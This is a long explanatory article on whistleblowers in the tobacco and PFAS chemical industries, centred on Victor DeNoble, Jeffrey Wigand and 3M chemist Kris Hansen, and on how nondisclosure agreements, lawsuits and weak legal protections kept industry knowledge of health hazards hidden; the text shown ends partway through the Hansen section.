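# Tobacco and Chemical Industry Whistleblowers and What Their Protections Achieved

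## What industry insiders knew and what kept them silent

A whistleblower is a current or former insider who discloses a hazard or wrongdoing to someone able to act on it. Some of the best-known examples come from the tobacco and chemical industries, where the company that sells a product often runs the early studies of its dangers, owns the results and employs the people who understand them. Outside scientists can do the same experiments, but they have to know what to look for, and they may start decades late. An employee who wants to tell outsiders what the company knows usually faces a contract that forbids it and an employer who can dismiss staff without giving a reason. Legal protections cover only some disclosures.

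### A study that Philip Morris withdrew

Victor DeNoble, a psychologist, joined the cigarette maker Philip Morris in April 1980 to study how nicotine acts on rats' brains. The company wanted a substitute molecule that would keep nicotine's rewarding effect without harming the heart. The *Written Direct Testimony of Victor J. DeNoble, II, Ph.D*, which the US government submitted in its lawsuit against the tobacco companies, describes the laboratory in detail.

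In the main experiment, a rat could press either of two levers, one that did nothing and one that pumped nicotine into its vein. Earlier researchers had used food to encourage pressing, which made it hard to tell whether the rats wanted the food or the nicotine. DeNoble's rats pressed for nicotine alone, and pressed more often when he cut the dose. They stopped when given a drug that blocks nicotine in the brain, but not when given one that blocks it only in the rest of the body, so the reward had to lie in the brain. Nicotine was a weak reinforcer in rats, weaker than cocaine. DeNoble accepts that this test cannot establish addiction by itself, but federal drug researchers used the same procedure to judge whether people were likely to abuse a substance.

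Philip Morris cleared Victor DeNoble's paper on nicotine self-administration in rats in January 1983, and the journal *Psychopharmacology* accepted it. In July managers told him to withdraw it. In April 1984 they shut his laboratory in an afternoon and had him kill the animals. He remembers being told that the work was inconsistent with the industry's position in litigation. The only study he recalls the company encouraging him to publish found that rats cut off from nicotine showed no change in behaviour, which suggested no physical dependence. This selective publication could have misled people who followed the journals, even if every result they read was true.

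This is one man's account, given for one side of a lawsuit years after the events, though company papers, including a 1983 memo about the restricted circulation of his reports, support parts of it. The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that Philip Morris denied that its research had found nicotine addictive and that it had suppressed the results. DeNoble's own caveat gives some support to the denial about addiction, but the denial of suppression is hard to reconcile with the fact that managers pulled a paper from a journal.

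The idea was not new to the company either. Thomas Osdene, later DeNoble's research director, wrote in 1974 that people who stop smoking react much like people withdrawing from habit-forming drugs, according to the Los Angeles Times (1995). His colleague William Dunn asked in a memo whether the company wanted to present smoke as a drug. He saw "dangerous FDA implications" if that notion went "beyond these walls" (the FDA, or Food and Drug Administration, regulates drugs). Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Tobacco Under Oath* reproduces the passage. Yet on 14 April 1994 the heads of the tobacco companies each told a House subcommittee that they believed nicotine was not addictive, as The Washington Post Magazine's *Reengineering the Cig* (1999) recounts.

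How much the silence delayed research is harder to say. Jack Henningfield, a government addiction researcher, estimated in Deseret News' *Firm Forced Withdrawal of '83 Study on Nicotine* that his field lost six years or more. He knew the work well because DeNoble had sent him the draft, but the two had also trained together, so this is an informed estimate from a friendly colleague.

Chemical companies left a similar gap. PFAS are a family of long-lasting fluorinated chemicals used in products such as non-stick pans and fabric treatments. For *The Devil they Knew* (2023), Gaber, Bero and Woodruff read 39 internal documents that a lawyer had obtained in lawsuits against DuPont. They found that companies knew by 1970 that PFAS were "highly toxic when inhaled", and that industry had several studies showing harm at least 21 years before public findings did. The review *Pediatric effects of forever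 chemicals may last for a long time* notes that 3M's researchers had also found two of the chemicals in fish in the 1970s. Thirty-nine documents from one lawyer's cases can prove that a company knew something by a certain date, but they are a poor guide to how many employees knew or objected.

### What employees sign

DeNoble had signed a nondisclosure agreement (NDA) when he was hired. It barred him from revealing specified information and had no end date. By one estimate in the law review note *Loosening the Confidentiality Straitjacket* (2026), nearly nine in ten US firms use NDAs, which cover more than half the workforce. Courts will treat almost any information as confidential if the contract says so and the restriction reasonably serves a legitimate business interest.

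A non-disparagement clause is a promise not to criticise. The US *Speak Out Act* (2022) defines it, for its own purposes, as a ban on negative statements about another party to the contract. An employee can breach a broad clause even by repeating what a newspaper has already printed. The cigarette maker Brown & Williamson included both confidentiality and non-disparagement promises in its agreement with a former executive, Jeffrey Wigand. *Promises of Silence* (Garfield, 1998) quotes the agreement as barring statements that might "reflect negatively" on the company or its products.

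In a severance agreement, an employer offers a departing employee money, typically in return for giving up the right to bring certain legal claims, and often for promises of silence as well. The money may be a lump sum or continued salary for a fixed period, according to the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC)'s *Q&A-Understanding Waivers of Discrimination Claims in Employee Severance Agreements*. Signing and keeping the agreement generally counts as acceptance. Senior executives often negotiate these terms when they join, the EEOC notes, while other employees typically see them only when they lose their jobs.

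When someone breaks a promise of silence, the company can ask a court for an injunction, damages or, in some cases, repayment. An injunction is an order to keep quiet, and anyone who defies it risks punishment for contempt. It is little use to the company once the secret is out. It also raises a constitutional problem because it stops speech in advance, but Garfield found that courts commonly issue injunctions to protect trade secrets. A Kentucky court kept Wigand under a temporary one for months.

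A company seeking damages may have a weaker claim than its lawyer's letter suggests, because it must prove its loss with reasonable certainty and show that the parties could have foreseen it when they signed. Garfield sees a further limit in a 1920 English case, *Weld-Blundell v Stephens*. An accountant carelessly let others see a letter in which his client had libelled two officials. The officials sued the client, who then sued the accountant, but the House of Lords held that the client could not recover the cost of his own libel. On that reasoning, a manufacturer could not make a whistleblower pay for the lawsuits that follow when people learn its product is dangerous, though American courts are free to reject the argument.

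Some contracts set in advance the sum a person must pay for breaking their silence. *Hushing Contracts*, by Hoffman and Lampmann, reports that the gymnast McKayla Maroney's settlement with USA Gymnastics set it at $125,000, and that the federation backed down after a public outcry. A court should enforce such a sum only if it is a reasonable estimate of the loss.

A court can order a speaker to repay what they gained by speaking. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980) the Supreme Court upheld an order seizing a former CIA agent's book profits, although the agency conceded that the book contained nothing classified, according to a commentary on the legal website FindLaw. Snepp had worked for the government, so the case is an imperfect guide to what a private company could win.

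Nondisclosure agreements (NDAs) do most of their silencing before anyone sues. The FindLaw commentary, *Defending First Amendment Rights in the Workplace*, argues that the threat of a ruinous lawsuit is enough to keep people silent, and DeNoble's experience fits. Philip Morris refused him permission to publish in 1985. He gave two conference talks in 1986 anyway, and a company lawyer sent him a letter after each, the second threatening action over any further breach. By then he had sent two papers to *Psychopharmacology*. One had gone to press, but he withdrew the other, the lever-pressing study, for the second time in three years, and no journal had published it by the time he testified. He mentions no lawsuit. This silence also makes court rulings a poor sample of NDAs. As *Blackmail and the Wrongful Non-Disclosure Agreement* (2025) points out, judges see only the few that somebody breaches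 and somebody else is willing to fight over in public.

Judges can refuse to enforce a contract that offends public policy, and they routinely do so when it conceals a crime. When Garfield wrote, it was much less clear whether they would do so when the contract concealed a hazard that broke no law. He cites a 1996 survey that found no reported case in which a court had refused to enforce a confidentiality agreement specifically because the employer had no legitimate interest in suppressing information of public concern. The constitutional right to free speech is little help because it restrains the government, not private companies. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, opposes companies censoring whistleblowers but acknowledges that the practice does not violate the Constitution.

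### Dismissal without a reason

Current employees also risk losing their jobs. Every US state except Montana presumes that employment is "at will", so an employer may dismiss a worker at any time, for any legal reason or none. The NCSL, an association of state legislatures, describes the exceptions. A union agreement or individual contract may require a cause. Many courts protect workers whose dismissal offends public policy, for example because they refused to commit perjury or reported a crime. But most states that recognise this exception limit it to policies in their constitutions and statutes, so a scientist who warns about a dangerous but legal product may have no violation to point to. Some whistleblower laws protect warnings about a "substantial and specific danger", meaning one that is serious and identifiable, even where nobody has broken a law.

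The National Conference of State Legislatures counts about seventeen states with a general whistleblower statute for private-sector workers. In other states, an employee has to find a federal or state law that covers the subject of the complaint, such as workplace safety, pollution or accounting fraud.

DeNoble later worked at the drug company DuPont Merck, which he says dismissed him over an error in work he had never done. When he sued, the company withdrew that explanation and told him that under Delaware's at-will rule it did not need one. The dismissal was unrelated to whistleblowing, but it suggests how hard it can be to prove a forbidden motive when an employer does not have to give a reason.

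### How the evidence gets out

DeNoble told FDA investigators in February 1994 that a secrecy agreement bound him. He met congressional staff in March and testified to a House subcommittee on 28 April. A witness can explain what a result meant and who asked for it, which documents often don't show, but the company can reply that the witness has misremembered.

An insider can also take documents, which are harder to deny, but copying them risks a claim for theft or misuse of secrets on top of any breach of contract. The first research based on internal tobacco documents appeared in 1995, and *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* credits it with moving health advocates from partnership with the industry to suspicion of it.

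During discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant papers and testimony, a court can compel a company to produce evidence even if no insider volunteers it. But somebody has to sue first, and the judge may issue a protective order that keeps the material from the public. Two settlements in 1998 and a later federal racketeering ruling forced tobacco companies to publish the documents they had produced, though they still withhold some as privileged or confidential, according to *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration*. Privilege keeps communications between lawyer and client secret, but the crime-fraud exception removes that protection from communications that further a crime or fraud.

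Regulators and legislatures can demand the evidence, but they don't always get it. In June 1994, Representative Henry Waxman asked Philip Morris for its papers on nicotine manipulation. More than a year later, he told the House in the Congressional Record that the company had withheld nearly all of them. He had still obtained some company documents, which he used to describe [more than a decade of secret nicotine research](S12).

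Evidence that emerges through one of these routes can be used in another. A farm owner sued DuPont in 1998 and obtained evidence about PFAS through discovery. In 2004, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used that evidence to pursue the company for failing to report what it knew. According to Gaber and colleagues, DuPont settled for $16.45 million, including environmental projects, while its revenue from the chemical was about $1 billion a year.

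### What protection means, and what would count as success

Protection against retaliation covers dismissal, demotion, a bad review, a lawsuit or other harm that an employer inflicts because someone made a disclosure. Statutes usually provide it through an employee protection provision, which forbids retaliation against workers who report matters the statute covers. A ban on dismissal would not have helped DeNoble in 1986, because he already worked elsewhere and needed protection against enforcement of the contract.

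Dworkin and Callahan observed in *Buying Silence* (1998) that lawmakers and judges had expanded protection against retaliation over the previous decade while employers wrote more secrecy clauses. The Speak Out Act limits such clauses directly. In sexual harassment and assault disputes, it stops courts from enforcing NDAs and non-disparagement clauses that people signed before the dispute arose. It does not extend to dangerous products or affect trade secret agreements. Cancelling a contract also does not always free the person who signed it to speak, or a journalist to publish what they say. CBS shelved its interview with Wigand in 1995 for fear of a claim for tortious interference, the civil wrong of inducing someone to break a contract.

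Protection against liability for taking documents is a separate issue. Trade secret law allows an injunction and damages even without an NDA, as *The Trump/Clifford Non-Disclosure Agreement* explains. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 exempts some confidential disclosures to officials and lawyers. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Don't Fear NDAs* lists it among the rules that limit secrecy contracts, along with a rule from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. The firm represents whistleblowers, so the title partly serves to advertise its services. The same SEC rule became an issue for AI developers in 2024, when whistleblowers asked the commission to examine OpenAI's agreements, according to a Washington Post report that the firm quotes in *Restrictive Employment Agreements*.

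Any of these protections could achieve something in four different ways:

- more people disclose hazards;
- they disclose them earlier;
- they suffer less for it;
- somebody acts on the hazard.

A whistleblower law can lead to action and still work too slowly. DeNoble's findings reached Congress eleven years after the journal accepted them, and that delay was a failure regardless of what followed. In 2000, Philip Morris became the first major tobacco company to admit that nicotine is addictive (Elias, Hendlin and Ling, 2018, *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction*). *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community?* reports that a 2006 court ruling barred the companies from rebuilding their old research bodies. But lawsuits, Congress and public opinion were all pushing the same way by then, so the order of events cannot show how much credit any whistleblower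 law deserves for the change.

### Timeline

| Year | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | Companies know that PFAS are highly toxic when inhaled | Gaber and colleagues |
| 1974 | Osdene compares stopping smoking with drug withdrawal | Los Angeles Times |
| 1983–84 | Philip Morris has DeNoble withdraw his paper, then closes his laboratory | DeNoble |
| 1986 | A company lawyer warns DeNoble twice; he withdraws the paper again | DeNoble |
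| 1994 | Tobacco executives deny that nicotine is addictive; DeNoble testifies two weeks later | The Washington Post Magazine; DeNoble |
| 1995–96 | CBS cancels its interview with Wigand, then decides to air it | Garfield |
| 1998 | Settlements open tobacco company files | *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration* |
| 1998–2001 | A lawsuit over DuPont's waste brings out PFAS evidence and ends in a settlement | Gaber and colleagues |
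| 2000 | Philip Morris admits that nicotine is addictive | Elias and colleagues |
| 2004 | The EPA pursues DuPont for failing to report PFAS risks | Gaber and colleagues |
| 2006 | A federal court rules against the tobacco companies | *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community?* |
| 2011 | A science panel's reports publicly establish human harm from PFOA, the PFAS chemical DuPont used | Gaber and colleagues |
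| 2016 | Congress passes the Defend Trade Secrets Act | *Loosening the Confidentiality Straitjacket* |
| 2022 | Congress limits NDAs in sexual harassment and assault disputes | U.S. Congress |
| 2024 | Whistleblowers ask the SEC to examine OpenAI's NDAs | Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto |
| 2026 | Confidentiality agreements still bind more than half of US workers | *Loosening the Confidentiality Straitjacket* |

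## Jeffrey Wigand and the agreement Brown & Williamson enforced against him

Philip Morris sent Victor DeNoble two letters, and he withdrew his paper. Brown & Williamson, another cigarette maker, went much further against its former head of research, Jeffrey Wigand, with two lawsuits, a court order and a team of private investigators. He talked anyway, but his story took almost three years, a subpoena and a leak to reach the public.

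Brenner (1996) gives the fullest account in *The Man Who Knew Too Much*, written for Vanity Fair. She spent days with Wigand and also interviewed his wife, his lawyers and a company spokesman, but much of what she reports from inside the company comes from his memory.

### The safer cigarette and coumarin

Wigand had a doctorate in biochemistry and nearly twenty years' experience in health care and biotechnology when he joined Brown & Williamson in January 1989. He earned $300,000 a year, ran a department of 243 people and expected to develop a less harmful cigarette.

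About nine months later, Wigand went to Vancouver for a meeting of scientists from the tobacco companies owned by BAT, Brown & Williamson's British parent. They discussed reducing the risks to smokers and finding a substitute for nicotine. One of them took about fifteen pages of minutes. Wigand says that Kendrick Wells, a company lawyer, then asked him to approve a version about three pages long. Wells testified that the chief executive had assigned Wigand to revise the minutes.

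In *Jeffrey Wigand Ph.D* (1996), the CBS 60 Minutes broadcast that eventually carried his story, Wigand explained why lawyers would care about meeting minutes. He said a company that claims it can make a safer cigarette implies that the ones it sells are unsafe, and smokers who sue can obtain the minutes. He says he complained to Thomas Sandefur, then the company's president, and that Sandefur gave the same reason for telling him to stop talking about a safer cigarette. Lawyers for Sandefur and the company called this account false. Wigand kept his job and kept quiet, and he admitted on air that he "took the money".

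Wigand believes a dispute over coumarin, a sweet flavouring, ended his career. The company had removed it from cigarettes but still used it in Sir Walter Raleigh pipe tobacco. In late 1992 Wigand read a report from the National Toxicology Program, a US government research programme, which found that coumarin caused tumours in rats and mice. He wanted the company to stop using it immediately. By his account, Sandefur said that removing it would hurt sales and that the company would keep looking for a substitute. Wigand put his objection in a memo. He told Brenner that he also asked the company's toxicologist to write a supporting memo, but the toxicologist refused. The toxicologist declined to comment.

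The company's lawyer, Gordon Smith, acknowledged the use of coumarin but said it had been "entirely safe for humans", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tobacco Firm Chief Lied, Scientist Says*. So nobody disputes that the additive was in the pipe tobacco. The claim that Sandefur knowingly put sales ahead of health depends much more on Wigand.

Wigand's knowledge also had surprising gaps for a head of research. He heard the names "Ariel" and "Hippo" at company dinners, but people went quiet when he asked what they were. They were BAT's health-related studies in Switzerland in the 1970s. Wigand says he learned this only after he had left, from documents that Merrell Williams, a paralegal, had copied at a law firm. Keeping a company's most sensitive research abroad limits what even a senior insider can later disclose.

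### Dismissal and a lifelong promise

In January 1993 Brown & Williamson announced that Sandefur would become chief executive. On 24 March it fired Wigand and had him escorted from the building. Wigand says the company cited poor communication and poor performance. Smith later said that Wigand had been "less than truthful" and abusive to colleagues. Personnel records that 60 Minutes obtained showed good appraisals for three years and bad ones in the fourth. That fits Wigand's claim that the company turned on him once he started asking questions, but he may also have become hard to work with, and Brenner herself found him abrasive. A warm reference letter from the personnel director is weaker evidence than it seems, because Wigand's lawyer had negotiated it.

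Wigand's contract gave him severance pay and continued medical cover, which was especially important because one of his daughters had spina bifida and needed expensive daily care. He complained about the terms to a friend at the company, who passed his remarks on to Wigand's former boss. A few months after firing him, Brown & Williamson sued him for breach of contract, arguing that the terms of his departure were confidential. It also stopped his severance pay and medical cover.

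The company settled the suit and restored the benefits only after Wigand signed a new, stricter, lifelong confidentiality agreement. Brenner describes it as so broad that he might breach it by discussing anything about the corporation. The remarks that started the lawsuit were about money, not the dangers of smoking. By suing over them, the company obtained a much wider promise from a man who could not afford to refuse. Wigand told Brenner that if the company had left him alone, "I probably would have gone away."

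Wigand's promise was permanent, but *Fighting Back* (Shepard 1996), an article in the American Journalism Review, says that the company had agreed to insure his family for a year, and that he decided to talk about Brown & Williamson after the insurance stopped. Brenner similarly writes that he refused to discuss the company until his severance package ended in March 1995. The prospect of losing the insurance seems to have done more to keep him quiet than the contract did.

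### Secret help, and testimony that later hurt him

In February 1994, while still bound by the agreement, Wigand met Lowell Bergman, a producer at 60 Minutes who had received a crate of Philip Morris papers about cigarettes less likely to start fires. Wigand would not discuss his own former employer, but he agreed to interpret the papers, and CBS paid him $12,000.

The FDA also wanted his help. According to *Jeffrey Wigand*, from the US public television series Frontline, he decided to give it after watching Sandefur and the other tobacco executives tell Congress in April 1994 that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. He taught the agency's experts how ammonia compounds can make nicotine act faster, and met secretly with its commissioner, David Kessler. He may also have helped the FDA ask for papers by name. An associate of the agency told Brenner that a tobacco company would otherwise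 typically respond to a subpoena by delivering a truckload of documents. By the end of that summer, Frontline reports, Wigand had helped the FDA obtain thousands of pages of evidence.

It is uncertain how secret Wigand's talks with investigators were. Brenner says the FDA promised to protect his identity, while 60 Minutes says he notified Brown & Williamson before talking to them. Around the same time, an anonymous caller twice threatened his children. Wigand said he did not know who the caller was.

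Wigand was less forthcoming when a Justice Department lawyer questioned him under oath about cigarettes and fires. He testified that it was impossible to develop a safe cigarette and that, as far as he knew, Brown & Williamson had never committed fraud. He later said he had been worried about his agreement and had followed the legal department's advice to keep to the company's position. He also said he had not yet studied the Philip Morris papers that changed his mind about fire safety. That could explain his answer about a safe cigarette, but it doesn't explain his answer about fraud.

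Brown & Williamson later used this testimony to argue that Wigand could not be trusted, which was a fair point to raise about a witness. But if Wigand's explanation is true, the agreement had helped the company both by discouraging him from accusing it and by producing a sworn statement that contradicted him when he did.

### Why CBS held the interview

CBS recorded its interview with Wigand in August 1995. Bergman had given him a note promising not to broadcast it without Wigand's permission, and CBS had also promised to protect him financially if anyone sued him for libel. On 12 September the network's general counsel, Ellen Kaden, warned the programme's staff that getting Wigand to talk might have made CBS liable for tortious interference with his contract. Weeks of argument followed, and in early November CBS management told 60 Minutes to drop the interview, before Bergman had finished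 checking the story.

James Goodale, who had represented The New York Times in the Pentagon Papers case, told Shepard what Brown & Williamson would have had to prove:

- Wigand had breached a contract;
- CBS had induced him to do so;
- CBS had not acted in the public interest.

Goodale thought that CBS would have won easily on the last point. Another media lawyer, Henry Kaufman, said that no company had ever won such a claim over a published story. Others were less confident. Several said that CBS was vulnerable only if it had given Wigand something of value, and it turned out to have given him the promise of financial protection, control over the broadcast and the earlier consulting fee. The fee was weak evidence of inducement because it was for work on a different company's papers. The other two were a bigger problem for CBS because they were meant to make it safer for a frightened man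 to talk, so a lawyer could present them as inducements to break his contract.

CBS had other reasons to be careful. Brown & Williamson had already won a $3 million libel award against the network. ABC had just agreed to pay about $15 million of Philip Morris's legal fees to settle another libel suit. CBS was also about to merge with Westinghouse, and Kaden and other executives who took part in the decision stood to profit from the deal. The family that controlled CBS also controlled Lorillard, a cigarette company that bought six brands from Brown & Williamson that autumn. A CBS spokesman said the merger had played no part. Nobody has shown otherwise, but the merger gave CBS more to lose from a large lawsuit, even one it would probably win.

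Press accounts differ on whether Brown & Williamson ever threatened CBS. Cornwell, in his Independent report *Whistleblower set to put a match to tobacco barons*, says that it did. Brenner says that Kaden acted on the possibility of a lawsuit, though nobody had threatened one, which would mean that the broadcast was stopped without any action by the company.

On 12 November, 60 Minutes ran a version of the story without Wigand. Five days later the New York Daily News, which had obtained a draft transcript of the interview, published his name and his main allegations. CBS then promised to cover his legal costs and losses in full. Brown & Williamson sued him on 21 November.

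### Two courts, two orders

The new suit accused Wigand of breach of contract, theft and fraud. The company said he had disclosed trade secrets and "competitively sensitive" information, and a Kentucky judge ordered him not to reveal any more. Meanwhile, Mississippi's attorney general, Mike Moore, was suing thirteen tobacco companies for the cost of treating sick smokers. He had subpoenaed Wigand for a deposition, or sworn testimony before trial. Brown & Williamson argued that the Kentucky order barred the deposition, but a judge in Mississippi ruled that the Kentucky court had no jurisdiction there.

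Both judges could be acting within their powers, since neither state's courts outrank the other's. Wigand lived in Kentucky and had made his promise to a Kentucky company, so a court there could order him not to disclose certain information and punish him if he disobeyed. It could not decide what evidence a Mississippi court heard. A Mississippi judge could order a witness to answer questions in a Mississippi lawsuit, but could not cancel the Kentucky order or protect Wigand from punishment when he went home.

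The US Supreme Court considered a similar conflict in *Baker v. General Motors* (1998), too late to help Wigand. A Michigan court had barred a former General Motors engineer from testifying against the company, but the justices held that this order could not stop a Missouri court from hearing his testimony in a case brought by other people.

A state's subpoena ordinarily has no force outside its borders, so Wigand could have stayed at home. By travelling to Mississippi, he was partly choosing to be bound by it. According to Brenner, his lawyer asked him there whether he realised that he could go to jail on his return to Kentucky. He could also lose his house if the company won damages. Some fifteen tobacco lawyers were waiting in the courthouse at Pascagoula, expecting him not to come, but he arrived very late and testified.

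That was on 29 November 1995, the same day Kentucky's Court of Appeals upheld the order he was breaking, according to The Seattle Times' *Tobacco Insider Interviewed*. Brown & Williamson asked for him to be held in contempt, and the Kentucky court set a hearing for 26 January. In early December, the Kentucky Supreme Court agreed to hear Wigand's appeal and suspended the injunction, according to *Kentucky court gags tobacco researcher, Mississippi court orders him to testify* (1995) by the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (RCFP). The suspension cannot have lasted long, because Brenner found him under a Kentucky restraining order again at the end of January. She mentions no finding of contempt. In March, a federal judge in Washington allowed him to testify, without telling Brown & Williamson first, to a grand jury investigating whether tobacco executives had lied to Congress.

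The Mississippi judge had sealed the deposition, so people outside the case did not immediately learn what it contained. News organisations, including CBS, asked him to unseal it. The Wall Street Journal then obtained a copy and published extracts on 26 January 1996. In them, Wigand said Sandefur had often described the company as being in the nicotine delivery business, which contradicted what Sandefur had told Congress.

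CBS broadcast the interview nine days later. Mike Wallace, the presenter, told viewers that a lawsuit was still possible, in a passage reprinted in the Congressional Record (1996). But a national newspaper had already published the main allegations, so Brown & Williamson would have found it hard to show that the broadcast had revealed a secret.

The subpoena gave Wigand a legal reason to speak, but the public heard him only because someone breached the court's seal, which a whistleblower could not have planned on.

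### The dossier

While the lawyers argued, Brown & Williamson collected material about Wigand's private life. It hired Investigative Group Inc., a firm run by the former Watergate lawyer Terry Lenzner, which produced a summary of about 500 pages called *The Misconduct of Jeffrey S. Wigand Available in the Public Record*. The summary had sections on unlawful activity, lies under oath, false insurance claims and mental illness, and noted that he had once returned a damaged knife to a manufacturer. Brown & Williamson also accused him of making a false claim over a $95.20 dry-cleaning bill. A New York publicist, John Scanlon, passed the allegations to reporters.

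Some of the allegations against Wigand had a basis. Police had charged him with shoplifting a bottle of liquor, and his wife cited abuse when she filed for divorce. He told Brenner that the court had dismissed the shoplifting case, and he disputed his wife's account of a violent argument in 1994. He and his wife both blamed the company for straining their marriage. His contradictory testimony was the most relevant because it bore directly on whether to believe him about cigarettes.

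Someone on the company's legal team decided to send the whole dossier to The Wall Street Journal. Reporters there checked the main claims and found that many of the serious ones rested on "scanty or contradictory evidence". They found the claim that Wigand had pleaded guilty to shoplifting "demonstrably untrue". Smith insisted that the dossier contained no material inaccuracies.

The campaign did little to help the company with journalists. Don Hewitt, the executive producer of 60 Minutes, had known Scanlon for years and at first believed him. After weeks of hearing about Wigand's character, he decided that the story should include the attack on Wigand. Hewitt also told Brenner that Scanlon had sent him two depositions, one of which he believed was sealed. In May 1996 Moore went to court to make Scanlon testify about whether he had leaked from a sealed deposition, according to PR News' *MISSISSIPPI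 ATTORNEY GENERAL SEEKS DEPOSITION FROM NEW YORK PR*. The allegation was unproven but embarrassing for a company that was suing a former employee for disclosing secrets. The Justice Department was also investigating Scanlon and Brown & Williamson for possible witness intimidation.

The company also demanded the unused parts of the interview from CBS and testimony from eight CBS employees. A New York court rejected the demands in February 1996, as RCFP's *Court quashes "60 Minutes" subpoenas in tobacco case* (1996) reports. The state's shield law, which protects journalists' material, required the company to show that it could not get the information elsewhere, and the judge pointed out that it could ask Wigand.

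Brown & Williamson had a case. Wigand had signed the agreement, accepted its benefits and then broken it. Some of what he knew about product design could be a trade secret, even if the dangers of coumarin were not. He had taken money from CBS and advised ABC's lawyers in their dispute with Philip Morris, and the Journal published his deposition before the tobacco companies had cross-examined him. Smith also argued, correctly, that CBS now had an interest in making Wigand look credible. Williams's documents, which the company had not written with Wigand in mind, were better support for him. Bergman used them to check what Wigand said about addiction and disease.

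The investigation of Wigand extended needlessly to his dry cleaning. He was by then teaching chemistry and Japanese at a Louisville high school for $30,000 a year, and his pupils and colleagues could see some of the accusations against him on a local television station. He had also received a death threat, and someone had left a bullet in the family's mailbox, though nobody has tied either to the company.

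### How the lawsuit ended

The suit was still pending on June 20, 1997, when the tobacco companies reached a $368 billion settlement with the attorneys general of forty states. The National Whistleblower Center's *Jeffrey Wigand* says that dismissal of his case was a condition of the deal, and Frontline also reports that the deal freed him.

The settlement never took effect because Congress did not pass the law it required, so the dismissal of Brown & Williamson's suit cannot have depended on the settlement becoming law. Most likely, the company made a separate commitment to drop the suit as part of the bargaining, and kept it when the rest collapsed. Neither the National Whistleblower Center nor Frontline names the document that released Wigand, so it is also unclear whether the company cancelled the lifelong agreement or only stopped suing over it.

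Wigand did not win in court. The Kentucky judges ruled only on whether to keep him quiet while the case went on. The case was dismissed before they decided whether a company could enforce a confidentiality agreement against someone who disclosed a danger to health, so a future whistleblower could not rely on it as a precedent. State governments secured his release from the agreement because they wanted him as a witness and had enough power over the industry to ask for it.

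### DeNoble and Mele

Victor DeNoble and his colleague Paul Mele had less to do with lawyers, and their work stayed hidden for longer. When Philip Morris closed their laboratory in April 1984, it offered DeNoble a much lower-ranking job, a cash settlement if he left at once, or his salary while he looked for another position. He took the salary and found a job within about two weeks. When he started giving talks in 1986, he did not depend on Philip Morris for a child's medical care. Even so, he says the company's first letter frightened him because he did not know how far the company would go.

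The agreement covered more than the lever-pressing study. Mele had shown that rats develop tolerance to nicotine. At first, an injection made them worse at pressing a lever for food, but the effect faded with repeated doses, and it took more nicotine to bring it back. Philip Morris refused to let the results be published, so Mele and DeNoble presented them at a conference without permission. They had also found that rats would work for a combination of nicotine and acetaldehyde, another chemical in smoke, at doses too low for either to have an effect alone. The company considered this so sensitive that for a time they had to call acetaldehyde "E-44". The finding was still unpublished when DeNoble testified in the federal case years later.

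Philip Morris's president, William Campbell, told Congress on 14 April 1994 that the company had not suppressed DeNoble's research, according to the transcript in Frontline's *Nicotine and Tobacco*, repeating an earlier company denial. He said that DeNoble had published two full papers and five abstracts on related questions, that the withdrawn manuscript did not conclude that nicotine was addictive, and that other researchers had already reported that animals would work for nicotine. Campbell added that Jack Henningfield, the government scientist who complained of being unable to cite the manuscript, had cited it in 1984.

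The 1984 citation weakens Henningfield's estimate that the field lost six years. But if the result was already well known, Philip Morris had little reason to withdraw the paper.

Accounts of the case usually say Philip Morris released the two men from their agreement because Congress asked it to. The dates are consistent with that, since DeNoble testified two weeks after Campbell. But DeNoble's own account doesn't mention a release, and he had talked to FDA investigators, congressional staff and Kessler before Campbell testified. The agreement had kept his research out of a journal, but it did not stop him from meeting officials once they sought him out. Wigand also helped the government long before he let CBS broadcast anything.

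Permission to speak came too late to recover everything from DeNoble's laboratory. He went back a week after it closed to open a safe and found the equipment, animals and data gone. Copies of his formal reports survived in the company's files.

### What these cases leave out

A case history is useful for understanding pressure because it preserves the order of events, which a count of lawsuits would omit. Wigand kept silent about his employer in public while his daughter's insurance lasted, and agreed to talk after it ended.

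But both men became well known because they eventually spoke, and Wigand had unusual help. A television producer spent a year and a half on his story. Richard Scruggs, a wealthy lawyer working for Mississippi, represented him for free and hired an investigator. The investigator's staff of seven dropped other work to answer the dossier. An employee facing the same agreement without those allies might well have given up.

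Other insiders appear to have held back what they knew. An executive at the cigarette maker R.J. Reynolds gave information to ABC but would not be named, which left the network without a witness when Philip Morris sued. In March 1996, weeks after Wigand's interview aired, three former Philip Morris employees came forward. One of them, the scientist Ian Uydess, gave the FDA a 24-page statement alleging that the company routinely adjusted nicotine levels. The timing suggests that Wigand's example may have encouraged them, though any of the several investigations then under way could also have prompted them.

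Employees who signed similar agreements and kept to them left no depositions or lawsuits to study. Wigand's department had 243 people, but most of them may have known nothing worth disclosing, so that figure cannot be used to estimate how many stayed silent.

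## Scientists inside 3M and DuPont and the hazards of PFAS

Brown & Williamson used a contract and two lawsuits to try to silence Jeffrey Wigand. 3M and DuPont seem to have needed much less to keep their employees quiet. Several employees knew that PFAS were getting into people, wildlife or drinking water, but most of them raised it only with colleagues.

The two PFAS that matter most here are PFOS and PFOA. 3M put PFOS into firefighting foam and used compounds that break down into PFOS in its Scotchgard fabric spray and food-packaging coatings. It also made PFOA, which DuPont called C8 and bought to make Teflon.

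### Kris Hansen and the blood banks

In 1997 Jim Johnson, a senior scientist at 3M, asked a 28-year-old chemist named Kris Hansen to check a strange result from an outside laboratory. The laboratory had been measuring PFOS in the blood of 3M factory workers and had tested American Red Cross blood for comparison. The Red Cross blood should have been clean, but it also contained a contaminant. The reporter Sharon Lerner, who spoke to Hansen dozens of times, describes what followed in ProPublica's *How 3M executives convinced a scientist…* (2024).

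Hansen identified the contaminant as PFOS. Her managers suggested that her equipment was dirty, so she cleaned the laboratory, checked her syringes and test tubes, and repeated the tests at the company that made her instruments. She analysed the blood of hundreds of people from more than a dozen blood banks and found PFOS every time. To show that her method could give a negative result, she needed blood without PFOS. She found it in some samples from rural China, where few people used 3M's products. Swedish blood from 1957 and 1971 contained PFOS, but blood collected before 3M invented the chemical did not.

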